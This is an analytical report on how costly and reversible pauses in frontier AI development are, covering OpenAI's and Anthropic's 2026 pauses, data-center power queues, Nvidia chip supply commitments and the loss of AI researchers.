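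In November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which improves with better methods as well as with more compute. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin points out that the two did not specify the first limit or who would check compliance. Without knowing who would check, a company with the required safeguards can't tell how long it will wait for permission to continue. In June, Anthropic waited 18 days in a case involving two models and one government.

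### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. Experts cited by Forlini estimate that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the July incident. That is less than four hours of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate, by Josh You's estimate. That range also excludes the pause itself. The chips that would have done the training kept costing money, and OpenAI lost the difference in value between the work they did during those weeks and the work they would otherwise have done.

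The August pause probably cost OpenAI little immediate revenue, because work on its products continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Any lost sales would therefore come months later, when they would be hard to separate from the effects of other events. The rush for Astra in September suggests that customers didn't hold the delay against OpenAI, though it can't show how much Astra would have earned in August. A company short of chips also loses less by delaying a model, because it can use the same chips to sell something else.

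Anthropic's 19-day stoppage is a better test, since the company had already put the models on sale. Two days in, when nobody knew how long the order would last, SiliconANGLE predicted that Anthropic would lose substantial revenue from business customers and that some investors would be put off. Sales figures for the weeks before and after would only partly show whether this was right, because some customers will have switched to Anthropic's older models, and the company kept much of the money from those who did. Abroad, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic suppliers such as Mistral AI.

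The companies put most emphasis on losing ground to competitors. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. He also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. These statements are plausible, but both companies are arguing for rules that would also bind their rivals, and that argument is stronger if pausing alone sets a company back a lot. Companies about to sell shares also have a reason to understate the setback. An outsider could check by tracking the gap between a paused company and its nearest rival for several months,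 but it is too early to do that for the November delay.

It is unclear whether rivals also paused, since a company can hold back a training run without telling anyone. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. But Axios reported in August that every major AI company had disclosed recent cyber incidents, so Google, Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek may have had their own reasons to pause. If some of them did, OpenAI and Anthropic lost less ground than they think.

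## Can a cancelled data center be revived?

A company that stops work on a data center can usually revive it within a year or two if it has kept the land, the permits and the right to draw power from the grid. If it has given up its right to the power, it has to apply again, which now takes about four years in the United States. News reports often call both cases cancellations.

### From empty land to running chips

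The developer starts by buying or leasing land and applying for local permits, which cover the buildings, the water supply and the exhaust from generators. The time this takes varies by location. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, mentions a STACK Infrastructure and Oracle project that reached a permitting impasse before Bloom Energy, a maker of fuel cells, became involved.

The developer also asks the utility for a grid connection. Engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the extra load, and the utility then builds any missing lines and substations. The industry calls the wait from the request to the delivery of power "time to power". The national average is four years, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to the property firm JLL, cited in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Customized Energy Solutions, a consultancy, expects a 500-megawatt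 campus in Texas to need four to six years.

Texas has the most crowded queue. By mid-2026, large users had asked for more than 438 gigawatts, according to ERCOT (2026), which operates the state's main grid. Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers. The highest demand the grid has ever met is 85.5 gigawatts, so developers can't build most of these projects. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of those ahead of it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a system meant for 40 to 50 projects received 225 new requests in 2025.

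ERCOT now studies projects in batches. Developers in the first batch had to submit their documents by 10 July 2026 and will learn in spring 2027 how much power they can have. By about June 2027 they must post financial security and prove that they control their sites. Everyone else has to wait for the next batch, which opens to applications in summer 2027.

A developer can avoid part of this wait by generating its own electricity, usually with gas turbines, but turbine makers have queues too. Siemens Energy quotes lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it expected to be mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of the year. In October it said that it had sold production slots for 2032 and its prices per kilowatt would be about 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025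 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*).

If the plant will also feed the grid, it joins another queue for generators. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the median time from request to operation had risen from under two years, for plants built in 2000–2007, to over four. The 2026 edition puts it above five, according to the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 4.8 years for plants finished in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 the year before. These figures don't cover data centers that only buy electricity.

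Every site also needs transformers and switchgear, which connect the high-voltage lines to the buildings. GE Vernova's grid-equipment business had $41 billion of unfilled equipment orders in mid-2026 and expected revenue of at most $4 billion in the next quarter. At that pace, filling those orders would take more than two and a half years. New orders were arriving at 1.7 times the rate of revenue, so the backlog was growing. An individual buyer may wait more or less time, since the backlog covers many kinds of equipment.

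Construction is faster. Building the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, according to Electrical Contractor. Epoch AI allows about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior and installing and connecting racks of chips. The chips can take half a year or more to arrive, and much longer when they are scarce.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, shows the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years. This can be true even if the wait for power is four years, because Epoch AI starts counting when work on the land begins. By then the developer may already have waited years for power, found a site with spare capacity, or arranged its own generation.

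### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose a developer applies for a gigawatt of power and gets it after the average wait of 48 months. Land and permits take an assumed 12 months, the shells take 24 if builders put them up at the same time, and fitting out takes 5. The buildings are ready after 41 months, 7 months before the electricity arrives. The longest chain of dependent steps is the grid study, the utility's construction work and the final connection.

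The developer could therefore pause construction for up to seven months and still open on the planned day, as long as it keeps its place in the queue. If the utility runs late, the developer could pause for longer.

The table compares three ways the project could stop for a year. The restart counts as complete when the site opens.

| What the developer stops | When it stops | Restart time | Opening date |
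|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting out and installing chips | Month 36, with the shells finished | 5 months, if it can get chips | 5 months late |
| Construction | Month 24, with the shells half built | 20 months, including 3 to rehire builders | 8 months late |
| The grid connection | Month 24, giving up its place in the queue | 48 months | 36 months late |

In the first two cases, the utility keeps working during the stoppage, which reduces the delay. In the last case, a one-year stoppage delays the project by three years, even though the developer still owns the land and the half-built shells.

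Buying turbines instead would not help much, because a developer that gave up a turbine due in 2028 and later reordered from GE Vernova might have to wait until 2032.

A Texas developer that let the June 2027 deadline pass and joined the next batch might lose less. If that batch ran on the same timetable, the developer would learn its allocation about a year later than planned. But it would compete for whatever capacity the first batch left, and ERCOT may give a project only part of what it asks for or move it to a later batch. ERCOT also offers faster access to customers who let it cut their power when local lines are under strain.

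A developer can lose its place in a queue when the grid operator changes the rules. In spring 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, replaced its first-come, first-served queue for power plants. According to Interconnection.fyi, PJM withdrew 353 projects, filed in 2022 and 2023, whose owners had not reapplied under the new process in time. A company that pauses a project and also lays off the people who watch for such deadlines could lose its place by accident.

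### Contracts that make stopping expensive

A utility that builds a substation for a data center wants to be sure that customer will pay for it, because the utility's other customers may have to cover the cost if the data center never opens. Several kinds of contract terms protect against this, but they also make restraint more expensive.

A take-or-pay term obliges the customer to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. A minimum demand charge works similarly but depends on the capacity the customer has reserved, since the utility sizes its lines for the highest load. A customer that leaves before the contract ends may owe an exit fee, which typically covers what the utility has spent but not yet earned back. The developer may also have to post financial security at the start, as ERCOT requires, and can lose it by pulling out.

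Debt adds to the cost, because developers often borrow to build and interest keeps accruing on an empty building. If the developer has borrowed against a tenant's promise to pay rent, the lender will want that promise to be binding for years, so the tenant can't easily leave either.

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Suppose a developer borrows the $14 billion at 7% and finishes a one-gigawatt building, but leaves it empty. Interest is about $1 billion a year. Suppose also that electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour and the contract requires payment for at least 80% of the full load. A year at full load would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, costing about $526 million, so the developer pays roughly $420 million a year for power it doesn't use. Interest and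 electricity for the empty site total about $1.4 billion a year.

If the developer has also bought chips that would last five years, they lose another $6 billion in value each year they sit idle. If the developer has another building with spare power, it can avoid much of this loss by using the chips there. Otherwise, the cheapest time to pause is after it signs the power contract and before the chips arrive.

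The developer could also end the contracts. If the exit fee and lost deposits came to $2 billion, cancelling would be cheaper than keeping the finished building empty for more than about 17 months. A company that doesn't know how long its restraint will last may cancel to limit its losses and end up at the back of the queue. An expected end date would make it easier to justify paying to keep the contracts.

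### What the developer can sell

A developer that cancels a data center can recover some of its money. It can sell land with a power connection, sublet a leased building if the lease allows it, rent out chips, and sell transformers of a common design. If the contract lets it transfer a turbine reservation, it may even make a profit on the transfer, since GE Vernova's prices have risen by about half in a year. It can't recover what it has spent on interest, exit fees, design work or preparing the ground.

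How much money a company recovers from a cancelled data center depends on whether other companies are also holding back. If it stops alone, rivals want everything it has, so it gets a good price and loses less money than one would expect. But those rivals then have its site and power, which keeps them ahead for longer than the cancellation alone would. If every company stops together, there are few buyers and prices fall.

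### Microsoft's retreat in 2025

Microsoft's slowdown is a well-documented case of a company that stopped expanding and later wanted to start again, though its reasons were commercial rather than caution about AI.

Microsoft had been building and leasing data centers faster than anyone, largely for OpenAI. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) estimates that it accounted for more than 60% of newly leased capacity from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. Then it stopped signing new leases. In January 2025 it changed its contract with OpenAI to let OpenAI use other cloud providers, and Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal (Fortune, 2025).

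In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen said that Microsoft had dropped data center leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. By late March they put the total at 2 gigawatts over six months in the United States and Europe, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. They attributed the cuts to an oversupply relative to Microsoft's forecast of demand and to its decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. Microsoft told Reuters that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would keep growing in every region, and that its plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year was on track.

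Patel and colleagues found that the reports had mixed up different kinds of commitment. The 2 gigawatts were covered by letters of intent, which bind neither side, and Microsoft had walked away from considerably more than that. It kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. Patel and colleagues thought Microsoft's freeze on 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects mattered more in the short term. Those projects were due in 2025 and 2026 and already had power and approvals. Work on the ground continued slowly, but Microsoft stopped putting up the buildings and delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. The Decoder noted that Microsoft still planned to spend more on chips and keep adding capacity overall.

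By November 2025 Microsoft wanted more capacity than it could get. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) estimate that Microsoft's pause covered over 3.5 gigawatts in total that it would otherwise have built by 2028. They describe Microsoft buying or leasing whatever it could find, including in remote places. Its main option for quick capacity was to rent chips from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and resell the computing power at a lower profit than it would have made in its own buildings.

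Microsoft's binding leases survived. It could also resume its own projects because it still held the sites, and it was about to start a second large AI complex on its Wisconsin campus. The sites under letters of intent had gone to Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon and others, and Microsoft didn't get them back. The letters weren't binding, so Microsoft had been able to drop them at almost no cost, but it also had no claim on the sites once it changed its mind.

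Microsoft's position relative to its competitors suffered most. Its share of the capacity that the largest cloud companies had leased in advance fell from a peak of over 60% to under 25%. OpenAI signed contracts worth more than $420 billion with Oracle, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect Oracle to make about $150 billion in gross profit on them. They conclude that Microsoft permanently gave up a large part of the AI infrastructure market.

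That is probably too strong a verdict on the pause. Ontiveros and colleagues also say that Microsoft was slow to build, and that more than two years after it broke ground in Wisconsin, the first phase was still not running. Oracle broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and started operations there in September 2025. OpenAI might have left anyway. Microsoft also had reasons not to want all of OpenAI's business, which would have made up nearly half of its cloud division's revenue within a few years, at lower returns than the rest. Still, Microsoft's forecast of an oversupply lasted less than a year, far less time than it takes to get a new grid connection.

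### Sites stopped by local governments

A town or county can also stop a data center against the developer's wishes. American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures CNBC counted on the November 2026 ballot.

A developer stopped in this way can take its staff, its chips and perhaps its turbines to another town, but not its grid connection, which belongs to the location. A six-month moratorium (a temporary ban) that fits within the slack in the schedule may not delay the opening at all. A two-year moratorium could delay the one-gigawatt site by well over a year, and a permanent ban forces the developer to start again somewhere else.

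Other deadlines keep running during a moratorium. A Texas developer under a moratorium in June 2027 would have to decide whether to post security for a site it might never be allowed to build on. If it didn't, it would lose its place in the connection queue, and the town couldn't restore that place even if it lifted the moratorium a month later.

These local limits may do little to slow the industry as a whole. Siemens Energy executives told analysts in November that the midterm elections were unlikely to slow turbine orders from data centers, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). Siemens Energy has an interest in that forecast because it sells the turbines, but developers who lose one site usually look for another.

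### What a general pause might do to investment

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how far investment in data centers would fall if governments paused AI development. The blog Bayesian Investor models something close to this, a two-year international pause starting in 2028, and describes some of the assumptions as fairly arbitrary.

The model assumes that spending on training falls by 90% at once. Cheaper compute then encourages people to use existing models more, which makes up for some of the fall. Shares in the largest cloud companies drop by 34%, or by 27% to 40% depending on how important AI has become to the economy. The length of the pause has little effect, since the drop is 33.7% for a one-year pause and 36.7% for a four-year pause. Investors are mostly reacting to what comes after the pause, when the author expects regulation to keep AI progress at about half its unrestricted speed.

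The model does not forecast data center investment, but its revenue forecasts allow a rough estimate of how many data centers a pause would leave unused. AI revenue in 2028 is $1.52 trillion without a pause and $911 billion with one, slightly less than in 2027. With a pause, it passes $1.52 trillion only in 2030. If the need for data centers rises with revenue, about 40% of those planned for 2028 would be surplus when they opened, but companies would need them all within two years. On these numbers, companies should defer sites rather than cancel them, because a developer that gave up its power allocation in 2028 and reapplied in 2030 might not be connected until 2034.

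A general pause would also shorten the queues, though perhaps not by much. GE Vernova had 122 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract in October, and says that about 20% of its customers are buying for data centers. If those customers account for the same share of the gigawatts and all of them cancelled, about 24 gigawatts would become available. GE Vernova makes about 20 gigawatts a year, so the wait would fall by little more than a year. The effect could be larger if some of its utility customers are buying turbines to serve data centers. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi had backlogs of 69 and 35 gigawatts in August, according to Jaffe (2026), and they also sell to customers around the world who would want electricity even if nobody were training AI models.

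## Can a forgone chip order be placed again?

A company that gives up an order for AI chips can place a new one at any time, but in late 2026 it would join a queue behind customers whose orders run as far as 2028. While it waits, it can rent chips if any are available. It can also wait for a newer generation of chips, which under some conditions leaves it no worse off than if it had never cancelled.

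### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, but other companies make them. Production starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to its customers' designs. The most important foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into processors. Its most advanced processes are called 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre.

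An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and several memory stacks by mounting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

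Each chip needs a processor, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of these limits how many can ship. A supplier with processors for 100,000 chips, packaging for 80,000 and memory for 60,000 can ship only 60,000. A buyer that wants to order again therefore needs a place in the queue for each, and its delivery date depends on the slowest queue.

Queues for advanced chip manufacturing and packaging were long in 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was short of capacity for both its newest processes and its packaging in the third quarter. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called packaging capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). TSMC plans to increase its packaging output from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028,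 according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026).

Packaging capacity can't grow much faster. New packaging plants take three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), and their machines take six to eight months to arrive. Bigger chips with more memory stacks also slow the machines down, so doubling the number of wafers won't double the number of chips.

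### Who holds the places in the queue

When a supplier can't meet all demand, it reserves shares of its output, called allocations, for particular customers. Chen found that Nvidia and Apple held most of TSMC's advanced capacity in September 2026, but allocations were shifting. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity for the chips it designs. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected AMD, Nvidia's main rival, to gain a larger share of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2027 at Nvidia's expense.

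Customers can secure an allocation by prepaying, which helps the supplier pay for new capacity. More often they promise to buy a certain amount over several years, and if the promise is non-cancellable, they have to pay even if they no longer want the goods. A summary of *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025* lists $3.5 billion in prepaid supply agreements and $50.3 billion in purchase commitments.

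Those commitments have since grown almost eightfold:

| Date | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The October 2025 figure comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's results, and the January one from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. The next two come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the latest from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

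Memory accounts for most of the July jump in Nvidia's purchase commitments. Of the $279 billion, $267 billion falls due by about January 2029. Nvidia spent $24 billion making the products it sold in the July quarter, so at that rate it had promised to buy nearly three years' worth of supplies.

Some of these commitments are less binding than the totals suggest. Nvidia notes in its quarterly filing that it can cancel, reschedule or adjust certain agreements before it places firm orders, though doing so may cost it money. The filing doesn't give the share of agreements this covers. Even so, a supplier with a commitment this large from one customer has less capacity left for customers without one.

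Nvidia's customers also book ahead. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, announced that AWS would deploy another 2 million GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) between August 2026 and the middle of 2028. Kress also said that the frontier AI companies were growing faster than their finances could support and lacked the credit to secure all the infrastructure they needed on their own.

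Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, which hold the places in Nvidia's queue. A developer that backs out of a rental contract gives up its claim on the cloud company's chips, but the cloud company keeps receiving them and rents them to someone else.

### What happens when a buyer withdraws

Suppose a company has ordered 800,000 GPUs, with 100,000 arriving each quarter for two years. After two quarters it decides to slow down and cancels the remaining 600,000.

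Depending on the contract, a buyer that cancels a chip order may lose a deposit or have to pay for chips already in production. In the present market the supplier may not enforce these terms, because it can sell the chips to somebody else. In August, Nvidia's customers were forecasting purchases that would double its revenue in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), while Nvidia expected supply to let it grow by about 70%. By 1 December, Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, had raised that to 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Even at 75%, about an eighth of the purchases customers forecast would go unfilled.

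The chips then go to another customer, possibly for years. If that customer signs for eight quarters, as AWS did, it will still have the slot when the first company changes its mind a year later. The first company then has to compete for unbooked capacity, most of which suppliers haven't built yet. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

The price will probably have gone up as well. Nvidia has raised its prices from early 2027 because memory has become so expensive, and TSMC was considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

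Suppose the company was taking 10% of the world's new AI computing capacity before it cancelled. It stays out for a year, then needs another year, its restart time, before it receives as much capacity each quarter as it used to. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new capacity doubles every nine months, so after two years it is about 6.3 times as large, and the company's old quantity is 1.6% of it. To get back to 10%, the company would have to order more than six times as much as before, from suppliers who have promised most of their output to others. A buyer that had stayed in the queue could have raised its order as supply grew.

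In 2020 carmakers cut their chip orders, and when they wanted the chips again they waited a long time for supply. In one way they were worse off than an AI company would be, since a carmaker can't sell a car with a part missing, while an AI company with half the chips it wanted can still train smaller models or serve fewer customers. But a carmaker can build as many cars as before once it gets back its old number of chips, whereas an AI company that did the same would still be far behind.

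A company that designs its own chips faces another difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic are both doing this, and OpenAI has already described a chip called Jalapeño. Such a company needs its own allocations of wafers, packaging and memory. If it withdraws, another customer can take over the capacity, but nobody else has a use for the half-finished chips. When it returns, though, it can choose among suppliers for some stages, whereas a buyer of finished Nvidia chips has to wait for Nvidia. AsiaAI.FYI reports that chip designers short of TSMC packaging are turning to Amkor and UMC, and Intel has its own packaging technology.

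When there are too many chips, a buyer can easily order again, but the supplier is more likely to enforce the penalty for cancelling.

### The H20 and the H200

When nobody else wants the cancelled chips, the supplier takes the loss. In April 2025, for example, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Demand collapsed, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, for stock it couldn't sell and supplies it had already promised to buy.

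In the following quarter Nvidia reversed $180 million of the charge, or 4%. The government began granting licences in August 2025, four months after it imposed the requirement. Yet H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, and the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never arrived. VectorShift attributes this to geopolitics and growing competition inside China, so the weak sales by then were at least partly due to a loss of customers.

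The H200, a more powerful Hopper chip, followed a similar course in 2026. Nvidia shipped some to customers based in China under US licences in the quarter that ended in July. These sales made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data center revenue, or under $890 million. Kress said they earned a lower margin than the rest of the business. Nvidia has left data center chip sales to China out of its revenue forecasts, including the one it issued in November.

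Nvidia's commercial incentives make a larger supply unlikely. Packaging and memory are short, and Nvidia can earn more by using them for newer chips for customers elsewhere. It also has no assurance that the government won't stop sales to China again. A licence lets Nvidia sell the chips but doesn't reserve the capacity to make them.

Nvidia itself hardly suffered. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, with almost no recovery in China. Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls. A supplier in a shortage can lose most of a large market and still sell everything it makes, but the buyers that the government cut off had no such protection.

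### Renting and buying second-hand

A returning company can get chips fastest by renting them from a cloud provider, as Microsoft did after its slowdown in 2025, but only if somebody has chips to spare. Kress said in August that customers were using all the Nvidia computing power in every cloud the company supplies. According to VectorShift's summary of the call nine months earlier, the same was true then, even of Ampere chips, which are two generations older than the Blackwell chips that made up most of Nvidia's sales in mid-2026. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but customers would be unlikely to double their orders if they had chips sitting idle.

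Nvidia expects the neoclouds to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts of rental capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. But a latecomer can't rent much of it, because lenders usually want a neocloud to promise its entire capacity to one long-term customer before they will finance a data center.

Nvidia has started to change this. Under a scheme it introduced in 2026, it guarantees to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity, typically for six years, and the neocloud can sell that capacity to other customers whenever they offer more. By July these guarantees totaled $36 billion, with payments beginning in fiscal 2028. If the scheme grows, a company without a long contract should be able to find more computing power, though it would have to offer more than Nvidia pays.

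A company about to slow down could do the same. It could keep its order, take delivery of the chips and rent them out on short contracts, then have them back within months. Renting them out gives other companies more computing power, but so would cancelling the order, since the supplier would sell the chips to them instead.

Buying second-hand chips is a weaker remedy. While every chip is in use, an owner will sell one only for at least as much as it could earn in rent. A company that wants 100,000 chips also needs the networking equipment that connects them, and few owners would sell that much at once. Buying second-hand might work for adding a few chips to a cluster, but it is unlikely to replace a cancelled order of 600,000.

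### Skipping a generation

The best hope for a company that has given up an order may be that it no longer wants those chips. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin generation in August 2026 and claims it produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation, Grace Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data center rises from about $25 billion to about $40 billion, so customers pay it about 1.6 times as much for hardware that uses the same amount of power.

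Nvidia chose the comparison, which is for running models, and a developer may gain much less when training them. Suppose a particular company actually gets 3 times as much computing per megawatt. A dollar then buys 3 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.9 times, as much computing as before.

Suppose the company cancelled a $10 billion order for the older chips a year before it could get the new ones. Had it gone ahead, it would have had a year's use of the older chips. At the end of the year it would have owned equipment whose work new chips could do for $10 billion ÷ 1.9, or about $5.3 billion. So by cancelling it lost the year's use but avoided a fall in value of $4.7 billion. In general, with P for the price of the order, r for the fraction of that price the chips are still worth when the new generation arrives, and U for the value of using them until then,

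cost of skipping = U − (1 − r) × P.

The company gains by skipping the order if a year's use of the chips is worth less than $4.7 billion to it. That is quite possible for a company that has stopped its large training runs, unless it could have rented the chips out for more. If the new generation were only 1.3 times better per dollar, the fall in value would be $2.3 billion, and skipping would be harder to justify. Waiting two years would double the use the company gives up.

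However, r depends on the supply of new chips, because old chips lose value quickly only if buyers can get new ones. While Vera Rubin is scarce, companies will keep paying high prices for Blackwell, much as they were still using Ampere in late 2025. So the shortage that makes a forgone order hard to replace also makes the forgone chips worth more.

A company that skips a generation of chips also needs a place in the queue for the next one. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia had purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major cloud company when it announced the first shipments, and that the product brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October. A company that wants to slow down should therefore try to convert its order into one for later chips instead of cancelling it.

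Keeping the data center also makes it easier to replace a forgone chip order later, because the site can outlast the chips. Nvidia expects one site in Ohio, where it is guaranteeing leases for OpenAI, to go through several generations of chips over 20 years. A company short of power loses less by waiting than one short of chips. If it has 100 megawatts and can't get more, older chips take up power that it can't use for newer ones until it removes the old ones.

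A buyer can't replace a forgone order with newer chips if it isn't allowed to buy them. According to VectorShift, US rules in late 2025 kept Nvidia from shipping its more competitive data center products to China. A Chinese company that had missed out on H20s couldn't order Blackwells instead.

### If everyone stops buying at once

A joint halt would keep buyers from losing their places in the queue to each other, but it would be harder on suppliers. Nvidia would have to renegotiate $390 billion in commitments, whereas its loss on the H20 came from only one product in one country. It would have strong reason to lobby against the agreement or ask for compensation.

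Suppliers would also stop expanding, and they take years to start again. If TSMC abandoned its packaging expansion during a two-year halt, it could package about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 instead of 260,000. A plant that it began then would reach full output around the end of 2031, so the shortage could last three years after the halt ended.

IFP's proposal to shift compute to serving customers could avoid this, because developers would keep buying chips and suppliers would have a reason to keep building.

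## Do researchers and know-how return after a slowdown?

A company that slows down can lose know-how because its researchers leave for rivals or because those who stay get out of practice. It can hire replacements for those who leave, though perhaps at a very high price. Faded skills are harder to replace if nobody else has kept them up. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or a few months, and there is little sign so far that they caused either kind of loss.

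### How often researchers change companies

AI researchers move often even without a slowdown. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured the share of each company's hires from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figure was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11% of its remaining hires each year and Meta 20%.

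At those rates, between 1% and 3% of staff would leave in any six-week period, with or without a pause. Over a two-year halt with no hiring, a company would lose between a fifth and a little over a third of its staff, even if no one resigned in protest.

A hiring freeze may do more damage than resignations. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a six-month hiring freeze would leave Anthropic with 37% fewer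 researchers and engineers than planned, before counting any extra departures.

Rivals can also try to hire away a slowing company's staff. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple to join Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, according to OODA Loop. The packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. A company that lost income by holding back its products would find such offers harder to match, even if it wanted to.

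Contracts offer companies limited protection against losing researchers. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period, and Fortune (2025) mentions strict ones among the tools AI companies use to keep researchers. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, doesn't enforce them against ordinary employees. British courts can enforce reasonable ones, which matters for DeepMind in London. These clauses also hinder a company that is trying to restart, because the people it wants to hire may have to wait for their own non-competes to expire.

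Some researchers do come back. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, a start-up that had raised about $2 billion six months earlier. Lilian Weng, another of its co-founders, reportedly followed in the summer (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Weng was to work on recursive self-improvement, which a restrained company might have to limit. Such a company may be unable to win these people back until the restraint ends.

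### Did the pauses of 2026 drive people away?

There is no well-documented case of a researcher leaving because of one of these pauses. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* describes repeated turnover among the people who run OpenAI's infrastructure and safety work, but doesn't connect it to the August pause. Zeki compiled its data that month, too early to show any effect.

The most prominent resignation of the autumn was over too little restraint. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon left even though it meant giving up his equity, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

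Researchers also leave when they can no longer do the work they came for. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after the company repeatedly refused his requests for more resources, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI was then moving staff and compute from long-term research to ChatGPT. At DeepMind, current and former staff told Nolan that the turn towards commercial products had put off researchers who joined for open-ended science. DeepMind also imposed a six-month embargo on some papers to keep its methods from competitors, and Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive.

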